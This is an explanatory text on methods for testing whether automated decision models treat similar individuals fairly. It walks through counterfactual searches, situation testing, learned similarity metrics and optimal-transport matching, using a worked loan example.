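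Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, test fairness by searching for counterfactual explanations twice, once with the sensitive attribute fixed at its real value and once with it free to change. They argue that if a person can reach the better outcome more easily when the attribute is free to change, that person can claim the model is unfair.

CERTIFAI uses a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection. The search needs only the model's outputs. It starts with random inputs that all get a different outcome from the person's. It keeps those closest to the person's real data, changes some of their features at random and swaps features between others. Then it discards any that no longer get the different outcome and repeats the cycle. For the census income data, Sharma and colleagues used a population of 1,000 inputs and 500 cycles.

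Users can also limit the range of any feature. Without limits, the program produced a counterfactual in which one person would avoid a prediction of diabetes by cutting their body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which is not feasible. With limits, it produced one with lower blood glucose instead.

The default distance combines numerical features and categories:

d(x, c) = (n_con/n) × NormAbs(x, c) + (n_cat/n) × SimpMat(x, c).

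Here x is the person and c is the counterfactual. Of the n features, n_con are numerical and n_cat are categorical. NormAbs adds up the changes in the numerical features, each divided by that feature's typical variation, as Wachter and colleagues proposed. SimpMat measures how many categorical features differ, so a change of race counts as much as a change of occupation.

This formula can easily hide discrimination. Dana's file has one numerical feature (income) and two categorical features (postcode and group). If income typically varies by 10 and SimpMat is the share of categorical features that differ, then changing income by 10 and changing group each add 1/3 to the distance. These proportions made a higher income Dana's nearest counterfactual.

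To compare the two runs, Sharma and colleagues define fitness as 1/distance, so that a nearer counterfactual has a higher fitness. They took 100 random people from the census data for whom a neural network had predicted an income of $50,000 or less, and ran the search with race or gender locked and then unlocked. They publish three of the cases:

| Attribute | Fitness when locked | Fitness when unlocked | Distance, locked to unlocked |
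|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.59 to 1.15 |
| Gender | 0.41 | 0.62 | 2.44 to 1.61 |
| Race | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.23 to 1.23 |

Sharma and colleagues treat the two gains as evidence that the model was unfair, and the unchanged fitness as evidence that it was fair. Dana's case shows why an unchanged fitness is weak evidence of fairness. If a change of group counts as a distance of 1, her distance is 0.2 whether or not her group is locked, even though Rule 1 penalises her for her group.

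The table below compares her with Omar, an invented applicant who is also in group 1 but earns only 25.

| Cost of changing group | Dana's distance, locked to unlocked | Omar's distance, locked to unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.2 | 0.9 to 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 to 0 | 0.9 to 0.5 |

Omar's results show that the comparison can reveal a penalty that a flip test misses. The flip test finds nothing because he earns less than 30 and would be rejected in either group. But he must earn 9 more to get a loan, while someone in group 0 with his income would need only 5 more. If changing group adds nothing to the distance, his distance falls by 0.4, which corresponds exactly to the penalty of 4. Ignoring group in the distance also matches how individual fairness treats an irrelevant attribute. Deciding how to measure the rest of the distance between people is harder.

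Gains need careful reading too. Unlocking a feature adds possible counterfactuals and removes none. If L is the set of counterfactuals with the attribute locked and U the set with it unlocked, then L is contained in U, so

min over c in U of d(x, c) ≤ min over c in L of d(x, c).

Unlocking any feature can therefore only raise the best possible fitness or leave it unchanged. If the search were exact, even a tiny rise would mean that there is a discriminatory instance near the person, although perhaps not at the person's own data. If unlocking race raised the fitness, for example, the nearest counterfactual would have a different race. The model would have to reject the same profile with the person's own race, since otherwise the locked search would have found that profile.

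A genetic search is not exact, and two runs can end at different distances by chance, so a small gain may be luck. Sharma and colleagues ran one search in each condition. Repeating each search many times would show how much the results vary, and letting the search change a feature that the model doesn't use would show how large a gain chance alone can produce.

### The burden on a group

The same distances can be averaged to compare groups. Sharma and colleagues define the burden on a group g as the average distance from its members to their nearest counterfactuals:

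Burden(g) = average over x in g of d(x, c*).

Popoola and Sheppard calculated the burden for people in the census data with the unfavourable outcome. It was higher for Black people and for the category "Other" than for the remaining racial groups, so on average people in these two groups would have had to change more to get the favourable prediction. Popoola and Sheppard describe the burden as the average distance between the counterfactuals of people in the same group, but the original definition uses the distance between each person and that person's own counterfactual.

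Burden can be lower for the group that a rule treats worse, because it is usually averaged over rejected people only. Suppose each group has 100 applicants with the same incomes: 10 earn 20, 30 earn 32 and 60 earn 50. In group 0, Rule 1 rejects only the 10 lowest earners. Each needs 10 more, so the burden is 1.0, counting income in units of 10. In group 1, it rejects the 10 lowest earners, who need 14 more, and the 30 people who earn 32, who need 2 more. The burden on group 1 is (10 × 1.4 + 30 × 0.2)/40 = 0.5, half that of the favoured group.

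The penalty raised the distance for every low earner, but it also added many applicants who narrowly missed approval, which lowered the average. If the auditor averages over all 100 applicants and counts those approved as zero, the burdens are 0.1 for group 0 and 0.2 for group 1, correctly showing that group 1 bears the greater burden. Fragkathoulas and colleagues note that auditors who care more about unequal errors than unequal approval rates can restrict the calculation to people the model rejected by mistake.

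### Explaining rejections by a model that never sees the attribute

Letting a counterfactual change Dana's group cannot reveal anything about Rule 2, because that rule uses her postcode instead. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) therefore looks for two kinds of bias separately. A model has explicit bias if it uses the sensitive attribute itself, and implicit bias if it uses other features that put the protected group at a substantial disadvantage.

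To find explicit bias, an auditor can train a model with the protected attribute included, then count how many rejected people in each group would get the favourable outcome if only that attribute changed. This is the flip test applied to real people, and its result doesn't depend on the choice of distance measure because nothing else about the person changes. The auditor can also change several protected attributes together, because a model might penalise Black women without penalising women or Black people in general.

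To find implicit bias, they remove the attribute and train the model again. For each rejected person, the program tries changing one remaining feature at a time. It tests the deciles of a numerical feature, or up to ten common values of a category. Let CoF(j, s) be the share of rejected people in group s who would get the favourable outcome if only feature j changed. Then

PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, unprotected group).

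Suppose a lender applies Rule 2 to two groups of 1,000 applicants with the same incomes, and within each group incomes don't depend on postcode. In each group, 300 people earn less than 30, 100 earn between 30 and 33, and the rest earn at least 34. Of the 100 people in the middle band, 90 live in postcode 1 in group 1 and 10 do in group 0, so the lender rejects 390 people in group 1 and 310 in group 0. Changing only the postcode would get 90 of the rejected people in group 1 (23%) and 10 in group 0 (3%) approved, so PreCoF for postcode is about 20 percentage points. A high enough income would get every rejected person in both groups approved, so PreCoF for income is zero, and the test correctly singles out postcode.

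Correlation with the sensitive attribute is not enough to give a feature a high score. In a toy example by Goethals and colleagues, a model uses pupils' school and IQ to predict whether they will pass. Hobby is the feature most closely related to gender, but it scores zero because the model does not use it.

They then tested random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on several public datasets. The gap in the table is the difference in favourable outcomes between the unprotected and protected groups, in percentage points. The table lists it for a model with the sensitive attribute, a model without it, and a model that also lacks the feature with the highest PreCoF.

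| Data | People whose outcome flips to favourable | Feature with the highest PreCoF | Gap in the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 13 women, 1 man | Marital status | 17.0, 17.1, 16.8 |
| Young offenders in Catalonia | 7 of 28 foreigners, no locals | National group | 17.5, 11.9, 1.0 |
| Portuguese pupils | 3 boys, no girls | School | 4.3, 11.5, 6.6 |
| US law students | 45 non-white, 3 white | Law school admission test | 15.9, 14.3, 7.5 |

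The pupils' data show why the two kinds of bias need separate tests. The model's explicit bias was against boys, but it still predicted success for girls less often. Girls had higher average grades than boys overall and within each school. But more of them attended the school with the lower average, and the model relied heavily on school. Removing gender from the model widened the gap, because gender had partly offset this disadvantage.

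In the census data, a single change to "married to a civilian spouse" or to the relationship status "husband" was enough to give a high predicted income more often for women than for men. Only men have the status "husband" in these data, so it is an obvious proxy for sex. Many explanation programs are limited to plausible changes and would not suggest this one to a woman. Goethals and colleagues deliberately drop this limit. In their example, every man in a hiring dataset is tall and every woman is short. An auditor needs to know if a woman would have got the job had she been taller, but an explanation limited to plausible changes could never include that change.

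Their accuracy figures also raise a doubt about the CERTIFAI results. The random forests classified about 86% of the census test cases correctly, while Sharma and colleagues report 99.2% for their network on the same data. Such a large difference suggests a fault in the CERTIFAI evaluation.

PreCoF also misses some cases, because it tries only one change at a time. In the law school data, nearly every feature appeared more often in explanations for rejected white students than for rejected non-white students. The white students were closer to the threshold, so a single change was often enough. Non-white students more often needed several changes, which the method doesn't count. A group that is further from approval can therefore appear less often in the explanations.

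The result also depends on the threshold. Goethals and colleagues added an artificial proxy for gender to data on bank customers and trained a small decision tree. The proxy had a large effect on scores but never moved anyone across the threshold of 0.5, so PreCoF did not report it. With a threshold of 0.7, PreCoF ranked it first. A version of the test based on SHAP values, which divide a prediction score among the features, found the proxy without using a threshold. This version would suit an auditor checking scores that several lenders might use with different thresholds.

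A high PreCoF doesn't show whether using the feature is unfair. Height may be relevant to a firefighter's job but hardly to a chief executive's. Goethals and colleagues want policymakers to use their method to find which features need justification, and they leave the justification to the policymakers.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a more direct way to check a decision about one person. The auditor neutralises the features that act as proxies and sees whether the decision changes. Under Rule 2, removing the postcode penalty would raise Dana's score from 28 to 32 and get her approved. The auditor must be able to query the model but doesn't need a similarity metric or a causal model. The result depends on which features the auditor treats as proxies.

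### Do approved profiles look like the other group?

Several ordinary features can together reveal someone's sex even if no single one does. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness Setting* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) looks for this with a second classifier, which predicts the sensitive attribute from the same ordinary features that the decision model receives. "Unawareness" means that the decision model never receives the attribute itself.

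Their example is Anna, a researcher whose bank refuses her a loan. A program changes the length of her employment contract, her income and her regular transactions until the bank's model approves her. The second classifier had identified her original profile as a woman's. If it identifies the approved profile as a man's, Cornacchia and colleagues count a counterfactual flip. They generate 100 approved profiles for each rejected person, and calculate

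CFlips = (number of approved profiles classified as the other group) / (number of approved profiles).

They average this share within each group and compare the averages. A fair model, on their definition, has a gap near zero.

On the census data, the gap between women and men was 67 to 74 percentage points for seven ordinary types of model trained without gender or marital status. The approved profiles for rejected women usually looked male, while those for rejected men looked female much less often. Cornacchia and colleagues then removed all the sensitive attributes and every feature strongly correlated with one of them, leaving six features. The second classifier still identified gender correctly for 74% of people, compared with 68% for always guessing "male". The gap fell to 18 points for a support vector machine but rose from 71 to 92 points for a neural network.

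The result depends heavily on how the program generates the approved profiles. For a model trained to make gender hard to predict from its decisions, the gap on the original census data was 8 points with profiles from a genetic search and 54 points with profiles from real records in the dataset. The test also depends on the second classifier. On the German credit data, the classifier used for the main results was right for 69% of people, no more than if it had labeled everyone a man.

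Even accurate counterfactual flips don't prove that a decision is biased. Suppose a lender considers only income, in a place where men earn more on average. To get a rejected woman approved, the program must raise her income, which makes her profile look more like a man's, while a rejected man's profile still looks like a man's after his income is raised. The gap in flips between women and men can therefore be large even though the lender applies the same income threshold to everyone. Whether that threshold is unfair depends on whether lenders should use income and on why women earn less. Cornacchia and colleagues describe Anna's result as a demonstration of bias, but their more cautious description of a flip as a possible warning sign fits the evidence better.

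To find the features responsible, they measure how strongly changes in each feature correlate with changes in the predicted probability of belonging to the privileged group. With the reduced census data, longer working hours pushed profiles towards "male", and clerical work pushed them towards "female".

Counterfactual flips (CFlips) also weight nearby and distant profiles equally. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity*, acknowledge this and propose a score based on ranking a person's approved profiles, mainly by distance. A profile of rank p adds 1/log₂(p + 1) if it keeps the person's original group and nothing if it changes it. The score is the total divided by the maximum possible. With three profiles, the ranks can add 1, 0.63 and 0.5. If only the nearest profile changes group, the score is 0.53, and if only the furthest does, it is 0.77. CFlips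 would be one third in both cases.

### The same decision for different reasons

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* looks for similar applicants who get the same decision on different grounds, so it compares explanations instead of decisions. It pairs each applicant with a real person from the other group who had the same true outcome and whose financial features, such as income and debts, are closest.

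For each member of the pair, a method called integrated gradients divides the model's score among the features. It compares the person x with a reference point b, known as the baseline:

contribution of feature j = (x_j − b_j) × average of ∂f/∂x_j on the straight line from b to x.

Both people must be compared with the same baseline. Suppose one earns $60,000 and the other $62,000, and the model weighs income identically for both. If each is compared with their own group's average, say $50,000 for the first and $55,000 for the second, their incomes contribute in the ratio 10 to 7. With a shared baseline of $50,000, the ratio is 10 to 12, which reflects only the difference in their incomes.

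The contributions form a list of numbers for each person. After scaling both lists to length 1, giving u and v, the inconsistency score is

½ × ‖u − v‖.

The score is 0 if the features contribute in the same proportions and 1 if their contributions are exactly opposite. The researchers can add it to the training objective so that the network learns to keep it low. They compared a network trained this way with an ordinary one and with methods that aim only to equalise outcomes. The percentages are the shares of people for whom the pair got the same prediction but different explanations.

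| Data | Ordinary network | Three methods that equalise outcomes | Network trained for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.56 (68%) | 0.54 to 0.55 (90% to 92%) | 0.21 (17%) |
| Census income | 0.48 (68%) | 0.58 to 0.60 (91% to 93%) | 0.08 (1%) |
| US mortgages, 2024 | 0.36 (51%) | 0.39 to 0.40 (50% to 52%) | 0.16 (1%) |

The paper's text gives the last mortgage score as 0.26 instead of 0.16. With either figure, equalising outcomes did not make explanations more consistent. On the German and census data, the three methods gave more pairs the same prediction, but the explanations within those pairs still differed.

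A high inconsistency score doesn't necessarily mean that a model treats the groups differently, because the matched people also differ from each other. For example, a model might add income and savings and ignore group. One applicant is 2 above the baseline on income and at the baseline on savings, while the match is at the baseline on income and 2 above it on savings. The model scores them equally, but their scaled lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the inconsistency score is 0.71. Scaling magnifies small differences most for people close to the baseline, which is the average applicant. The pairs can also differ in features that the matching leaves out, such as marital status.

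*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* acknowledges that differences between matched people can raise the score, and its simulated data suggest that the effect is large. In those data, only financial features determined the true outcome. An ordinary network learned to predict that outcome almost perfectly but still scored 0.29, and 39% of people were classed as having the same prediction but a different explanation.

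Training for consistency can also equalize error rates without producing a useful model. On the German data, a network trained for accuracy and consistency, with no separate requirement of equal outcomes, had no gap in error rates between men and women and an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.8235. Because 70% of applicants in the dataset are good risks, a model that approves everyone gets the same F1 score, and it also has no gap in error rates. The network's results therefore may not show, as the paper suggests, that consistent reasoning promotes equal outcomes.

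## Who counts as a similar person?

Dana can also compare her rejection with the lender's decision about a real applicant from group 0. This comparison doesn't require running the lender's software, because both decisions already exist, and it avoids the objection that the other applicant is imaginary. But the two applicants will usually differ in more than their group, so someone has to judge which differences matter.

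Civil rights organisations and researchers have long avoided this problem by creating the pair themselves. In a situation test, two trained testers, one from a minority and one from the majority, approach the same landlord or employer with matching incomes, qualifications and stories. In a correspondence study, researchers send written applications that match except for names suggesting different sexes or races. An auditor who has only records of past decisions must look for matches in them.

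### Comparing rejection rates among neighbours

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) turned situation testing into a search of this kind. For each person in the protected group, the program finds the k most similar members of that group and the k most similar members of the other group. It then subtracts one rejection rate from the other:

gap = (number rejected among the k nearest in group 1)/k − (number rejected among the k nearest in group 0)/k.

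If the gap exceeds a threshold set by the auditor, such as 0.1, the program flags the person as a possible victim of discrimination.

It matters that the program searches each group separately. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) contrasts situation testing with a measure called consistency, which compares each person's decision y_i with those of the k nearest neighbours from any group. With N people in the data,

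C = 1 − (1/(kN)) × sum over people i and their neighbours j of |y_i − y_j|.

The survey describes a case in which every black resident is rejected and every white resident is accepted. If each person's nearest neighbours all belong to that person's own group, they all got the same decision as that person, and C takes its perfect value of 1.

The choice of k, the number of neighbours, is a compromise. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2025) tried values from 15 to 250, and note that 30 is common in situation tests done without algorithms. With few neighbours, the result depends heavily on chance. If the true rejection rate is 50% in both groups and k is 30, chance alone produces a gap of at least 0.1 against the person about a quarter of the time.

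A search for many neighbours has to include people who aren't very similar. Suppose the lender has 30 applicants from group 1 at each income level in postcode 1, but only three from group 0. Within that postcode, the search can find 30 people in group 1 at Dana's income level. In group 0 it must cover ten income levels, including people who earn 34 or more, whom Rule 2 approves. The resulting gap comes from income, even though the lender treated residents of that postcode alike. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* guards against this by leaving a person unmatched if the nearest candidate is too far away. One member of group 0 can also serve as the comparator for many people. Optimal transport avoids this problem by pairing the two groups as wholes.

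"Nearest" requires a distance that can combine an income with a postcode. A common choice is the formula that the statistician John Gower published in 1971, which scales the difference on each of n features to lie between 0 and 1 and takes the average:

d(x, y) = (1/n) × sum over features j of d_j(x, y).

For a numeric feature, d_j is |x_j − y_j| divided by the feature's range in the data. For a categorical feature, d_j is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't. The user can replace ordered categories, such as levels of education, with their ranks and treat them as numbers. The user can give some features more weight than others.

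Scaling each feature by its range determines how much a difference in one feature counts relative to a difference in another. If incomes in the lender's data run from 0 to 99, a different postcode counts as much as the full income gap between the poorest and richest applicants. Adding one applicant with an income of 990 would shrink the scaled income differences between existing applicants to a tenth of their former size.

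### Ed or Finn?

Two applicants from group 0 could be Dana's comparator under Rule 2, which subtracts 4 from the income of everyone in postcode 1. In the table, a difference of 10 in income counts as a distance of 1, and a difference in postcode counts as a distance of w.

| Applicant | Income | Postcode | Group | Decision | Distance from Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 32 | 1 | 1 | Rejected | 0 |
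| Ed | 33 | 1 | 0 | Rejected | 0.1 |
| Finn | 32 | 0 | 0 | Approved | w |

If w is above 0.1, Ed is nearer. The lender rejected him too, so its decision about Dana passes the test. If w is below 0.1, Finn is nearer and the decision fails, even though the rule, the records and the decision are the same.

Using more neighbours doesn't make the result independent of w. Suppose many applicants have incomes close to Dana's. If w is large, all her neighbours in both groups live in postcode 1, the lender rejected all of them, and the gap is 0. If w is zero, the search doesn't use postcode, so about 90% of her neighbours in group 1 live in postcode 1, compared with about 10% in group 0, and the gap is about 0.8. The metric matters most when a rule works through a proxy, as this one does through postcode. Under Rule 1, which penalises group 1 directly, the lender would approve both Ed and Finn, so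 Dana's rejection fails the test for any w.

An auditor who uses Gower's formula without weights has already chosen Ed as the more similar person, because his distance from Dana is about 0.005 and Finn's is 0.5. The method in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* would choose Finn, because it matches people only on financial features. Each feature must reflect the ability to repay, be legal for lenders to use and not be a strong proxy for a protected attribute. The paper excludes residential postcodes as a proxy for race, citing historical redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Excluding postcodes is the same as setting w to zero.

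Perhaps the weights could be learned from the data. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns a weighted distance for situation testing. But in any such approach, the data may contain the discrimination under investigation. An auditor who fitted weights to the decisions made under Rule 2 would find that living in postcode 1 counts against an applicant as much as earning 4 less. That would set w at 0.4 and make Ed the comparator, so the lender would pass a test that included its own postcode penalty.

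Even when everyone accepts a feature as relevant, it can be unclear whom to compare someone with. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) gives the example of a university that considers only publications when it grants tenure. It turns down Clara and Mike, who have 12 papers each, but grants tenure to Vincent, who has 18. Clara is a mother, and research suggests that women in academia lose more working time to parenthood than men do. Her claim of unfair treatment fails if she is compared with Mike, since both were turned down. But if motherhood kept her from publishing about six more papers, Vincent may be the better comparison, and her claim would then succeed.

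Álvarez and Ruggieri call Mike the *ceteris paribus*, or all-else-equal, comparator and Vincent the *mutatis mutandis*, or adjusted, comparator. They argue that choosing a comparator means taking a moral position on what similarity is, but they don't argue that either choice is right. The choice also affects how much discrimination an auditor finds. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), they found more cases with adjusted comparators than with standard situation testing.

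### Asking people for the metric

Few people could say what number w should be, but many could say whether Dana is more like Ed or Finn. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) builds a metric from the judgments of a "fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter judges whether a is closer to b or to c, and also says exactly how far apart some pairs of people are. Ilvento expects people to find the comparisons much easier, and designs the method to need few exact distances.

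The method starts by picking one person, r, as a representative. Comparisons are enough to sort everyone else by distance from r. For 1,000 people this takes roughly 10,000 questions, while there are 499,500 pairs whose distances one might otherwise have to ask about. The arbiter then gives the distance from r to the first and last person in the sorted list. If the two distances differ by more than a chosen margin, the program splits the list in half and repeats the questions for each half. Otherwise everyone in that stretch gets the same distance. The distance between any two people x and y is then estimated as

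D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|.

Apart from rounding, this estimate is never larger than the true distance, because one side of a triangle is at least as long as the difference between the other two. Individual fairness limits how differently a lender may treat two people based on the distance between them, so a lender who meets the limit for an underestimated distance also meets it for the true one.

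But the estimate can be much too small. Suppose Dana is the representative and w is 0.1. Ed and Finn are then equally far from her, so the estimated distance between them is zero, although the true distance is 0.2. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. Underestimates are safe for someone building a fair model, but they can lead an auditor to flag a difference in treatment that the true distance would allow.

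Ilvento's main results assume a single arbiter, or several who always agree, whose opinions never change and whose answers never conflict. A relaxed version lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to judge and tolerates limited errors in the numbers. The paper proves that the method works under these assumptions but doesn't test it with real arbiters.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numerical questions and allow for wrong answers. They assume that judges are more likely to err when a comparison is close. In Dana's case, the probability that a judge calls Finn the more similar is

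exp(d²(Dana, Ed)) / [exp(d²(Dana, Ed)) + exp(d²(Dana, Finn))].

If Ed and Finn are equally far from her, the answer is a coin toss. If Ed's squared distance is greater by 2, the judge says "Finn" 88% of the time. The metric itself is a Mahalanobis distance, which works like ordinary straight-line distance but lets a matrix K set the weight of each feature and of each combination of features:

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)].

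The algorithm makes a rough estimate of K from all the answers, then adjusts it step by step to make those answers as probable as possible. It needs the rough estimate because the adjustment can go wrong if it starts too far from the true K. Olson and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true K as the number of people and steps grows. In their experiments, models trained to be fair under the estimated metric were about as fair under the true one. This check requires the true metric, which is unknown when the judges are real.

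Other methods require examples of similar pairs or groups. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for each. FACE starts with groups of examples that should be treated as comparable. It finds the directions in which members of a group differ most, treats these as the sensitive directions and ignores them when measuring distance. EXPLORE starts with pairs that a person has marked as comparable or not, and fits a Mahalanobis distance under which the comparable pairs are close. FACE makes better use of clean groups, while EXPLORE works better when people disagree about which examples are comparable.

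Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. They gave FACE 1,200 popular baby names from New York as one comparable group, reasoning that a CV-screening program should treat all names alike. They gave EXPLORE 50,000 pairs of names labelled comparable and 50,000 pairs of positive and negative words labelled not comparable. Under the ordinary distance, the embeddings showed seven racist, sexist or otherwise unwanted associations, such as one between male names and careers. Each method made five of these statistically insignificant and preserved three harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasant words.

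They also used EXPLORE on the census income data, but without human judges. Two people counted as comparable if they were of opposite sex and in the same income bracket, and as not comparable if their brackets differed. With the resulting metric, a model's predictions stayed the same under changes of sex or race about 99% of the time, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary model. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high and low earners, fell from 83% to 79%. An earlier metric had already reached 98.4% with the same training method, so the learned one added little. The learned metric also bases similarity on actual pay, so if an employer underpaid a woman because of her sex, she would count as similar to lower-paid men.

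For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited twenty Americans who said they had served on a jury. Each read about the same 200 defendants, rated on a five-point scale how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years, and said whether they would grant bail. The researchers took equal or nearby ratings as a sign of similarity, fitted metrics to the ratings of 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned metrics were only slightly better than ordinary distance at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the nearest neighbours, but clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to that of a third.

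When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison test with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, the error rate was 31% to 40% with ordinary distance and 29% to 38% with the best learned metric. The improvement was only two to five percentage points, though they call it a large margin.

The participants' disagreements may matter more than the choice of method. On average, participants would have granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, but one would have granted it to none of them and another to 76.5%. None of the three questions was about fairness or similarity. Two defendants count as similar in this study if people expect the same of them, and the participants had seen each defendant's demographic details. If they thought members of one group were more dangerous, the metric based on their ratings would include that belief.

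Jung and colleagues (2019) do without a metric. They ask judges whether one person should be treated better than another, according to Olson and colleagues, and use the answers as constraints when training the model, according to Wang and colleagues. Judges may find it easier to say that Dana deserves at least as good a decision as Ed than to say how alike the two are. But that answer doesn't provide a distance for comparing other applicants.

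### Does the metric already contain the verdict?

Deciding whether Dana is more like Ed or more like Finn means deciding how much her postcode matters for a loan, so a judge can't settle it before considering discrimination. If her postcode hardly matters, she is more like Finn and Rule 2 is unfair to her, but if she is more like Ed, this comparison gives her no grounds for complaint.

The legal scholar Peter Westen made the general form of this objection in 1982. He argued that the principle of treating likes alike has no content until some other value determines who is alike, and that once we have that value, the principle is superfluous. Burton's *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* summarises the argument as reducing statements about equality to simpler statements about rights. If lenders have no right to penalise a postcode, Dana can object to Rule 2 without finding Finn, and if they do have that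 right, finding him doesn't help her.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, uses two imaginary universities to apply the objection to similarity metrics. One trains its admissions software on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The software predicts success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other university adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Both can claim to treat similar people similarly, because each university's decisions satisfy Dwork and colleagues' inequality under some metric. Under the second university's metric, a white applicant with a score of 1400 and a black applicant with 1250 count as close. You can't tell which metric is fair from the idea of similarity alone, or from better data, since race does predict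 success at the first university.

Fleisher also doubts that human judges can make the approach work. Averaging many answers removes random errors but preserves a bias that most of the judges share. Ilvento requires an arbiter without explicit biases, but that arbiter could still have unconscious ones. The proof by Olson and colleagues has the same limit. It shows that more answers bring the estimate closer to the metric behind the judges' answers, whether or not that metric is fair.

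These arguments succeed against the claim that individual fairness defines fairness, but they are weaker against its use as a test. Fleisher considers the reply that a metric can usefully collect moral judgements that people have already made, and finds it promising for tasks where a coherent metric exists. One such judgement might be a regulator's decision that postcodes should not count. Once that decision is written into a metric, a program can check 100,000 loans for violations that nobody would have found by reading the files.

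Publishing a metric also lets people dispute specific choices in it. Dwork and colleagues want metrics to be public, and point out that lenders, colleges and advertisers already use measures of similarity, such as credit scores. Suppose Dana's lender had to declare that it sets w at 0.4. A regulator could then ask why living in postcode 1 should count as much as 4,000 in income, and whether repayment records support this. Without a declared metric, the lender can look at the decisions first and then present Ed as the obvious comparison. For the same reason, an auditor should settle on the metric before seeing the results.

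Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (2025), argue that any failure of individual fairness should be demonstrable with finite evidence. Once w is fixed below 0.1, the files of Dana and Finn are enough to show a failure.

Some tasks may have no single correct metric. Fleisher imagines a committee choosing between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same, and the committee can't decide. Then Claire retakes the test and scores 20 points higher, but the committee still can't decide. Let A be an ideal applicant, B Bridget, C Claire and C+ Claire with her new score. If indecision means equal distance from the ideal, then

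d(A, B) = d(A, C) and d(A, B) = d(A, C+), but d(A, C+) < d(A, C),

which no numbers can satisfy. Fleisher concludes that charity and scientific achievement have no common measure here, so no metric can represent the committee's values.

The contradiction depends on treating indecision as an exact tie. A committee that can't decide may instead accept a range of distances, which an auditor can work with. For Dana, the auditor could report that Rule 2 fails for any w below 0.1 and passes for any w above it, and leave the lender and its critics to argue about w. Fleisher recommends using group statistics alongside individual tests. Regardless of w, these would show that Rule 2 rejects more of group 1 than of group 0 even when their incomes are the same.

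## How does optimal transport pair the members of two groups?

Optimal transport matches everyone at once, unlike a nearest-neighbour search. It pairs each member of one group with a different member of the other, choosing the pairs so that their total cost is as low as possible. The cost of a pair is usually a measure of how different the two people are.

Four people apply to the lender that uses Rule 2, which subtracts 4 from the income of anyone in postcode 1 and approves scores of at least 30.

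| Applicant | Group | Income | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 32 | 1 | Rejected |
| Omar | 1 | 25 | 0 | Rejected |
| Ed | 0 | 33 | 1 | Rejected |
| Hugo | 0 | 40 | 0 | Approved |

Going by income alone, Ed is the nearest match for both Dana and Omar. But he can have only one partner, which leaves two ways to form the pairs. If the cost of a pair is the squared difference in income, the totals are:

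- Dana with Ed, Omar with Hugo: 1² + 15² = 226
- Dana with Hugo, Omar with Ed: 8² + 8² = 128

The optimal transport map is the matching with the smallest sum of squared differences, so it pairs Dana with Hugo and Omar with Ed. Without squaring, the differences would add up to 16 in both matchings. Squaring makes one very unequal pair count more than two moderately unequal ones.

With a single feature, a squared cost pairs people of the same rank, so Dana, the higher earner in her group, is paired with Hugo, the higher earner in his. With several features there is no single ranking, but the map tends to keep people in a similar position within their group. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) applied such a map to the body measurements of 247 men and 260 women. The female counterpart of a man who was 190 cm tall and weighed 80 kg was 177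 cm tall and weighed 59 kg.

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, turned such maps into a fairness test. For two groups of n people, they look for the one-to-one matching f that minimises

(1/n) × sum over people x in one group of c(x, f(x)),

where the cost c is the squared L1 distance. This adds up the absolute differences in all d features and squares the total:

c(x, x′) = (|x₁ − x′₁| + … + |x_d − x′_d|)².

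The auditor still has to decide how much each feature counts. As before, let a difference of 10 in income count as 1 and a difference in postcode as w. If Dana is paired with Hugo and Omar with Ed, the squared distances add up to 2(0.8 + w)², because both pairs differ in postcode. If Dana is paired with Ed and Omar with Hugo, they add up to 0.1² + 1.5² = 2.26. When w is above about 0.26, the second total is smaller, so Dana's counterpart is Ed.

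### Who flips, and why the totals match approval rates

FlipTest runs the model on each person and their counterpart. The flipset is the set of people whose outcome differs from their counterpart's. A person is in the positive flipset if the model outputs 1 for them and 0 for their counterpart, and in the negative flipset if the outputs are reversed. The people who may have been harmed are in the negative flipset when 1 means "hire" and in the positive flipset when 1 means "high risk".

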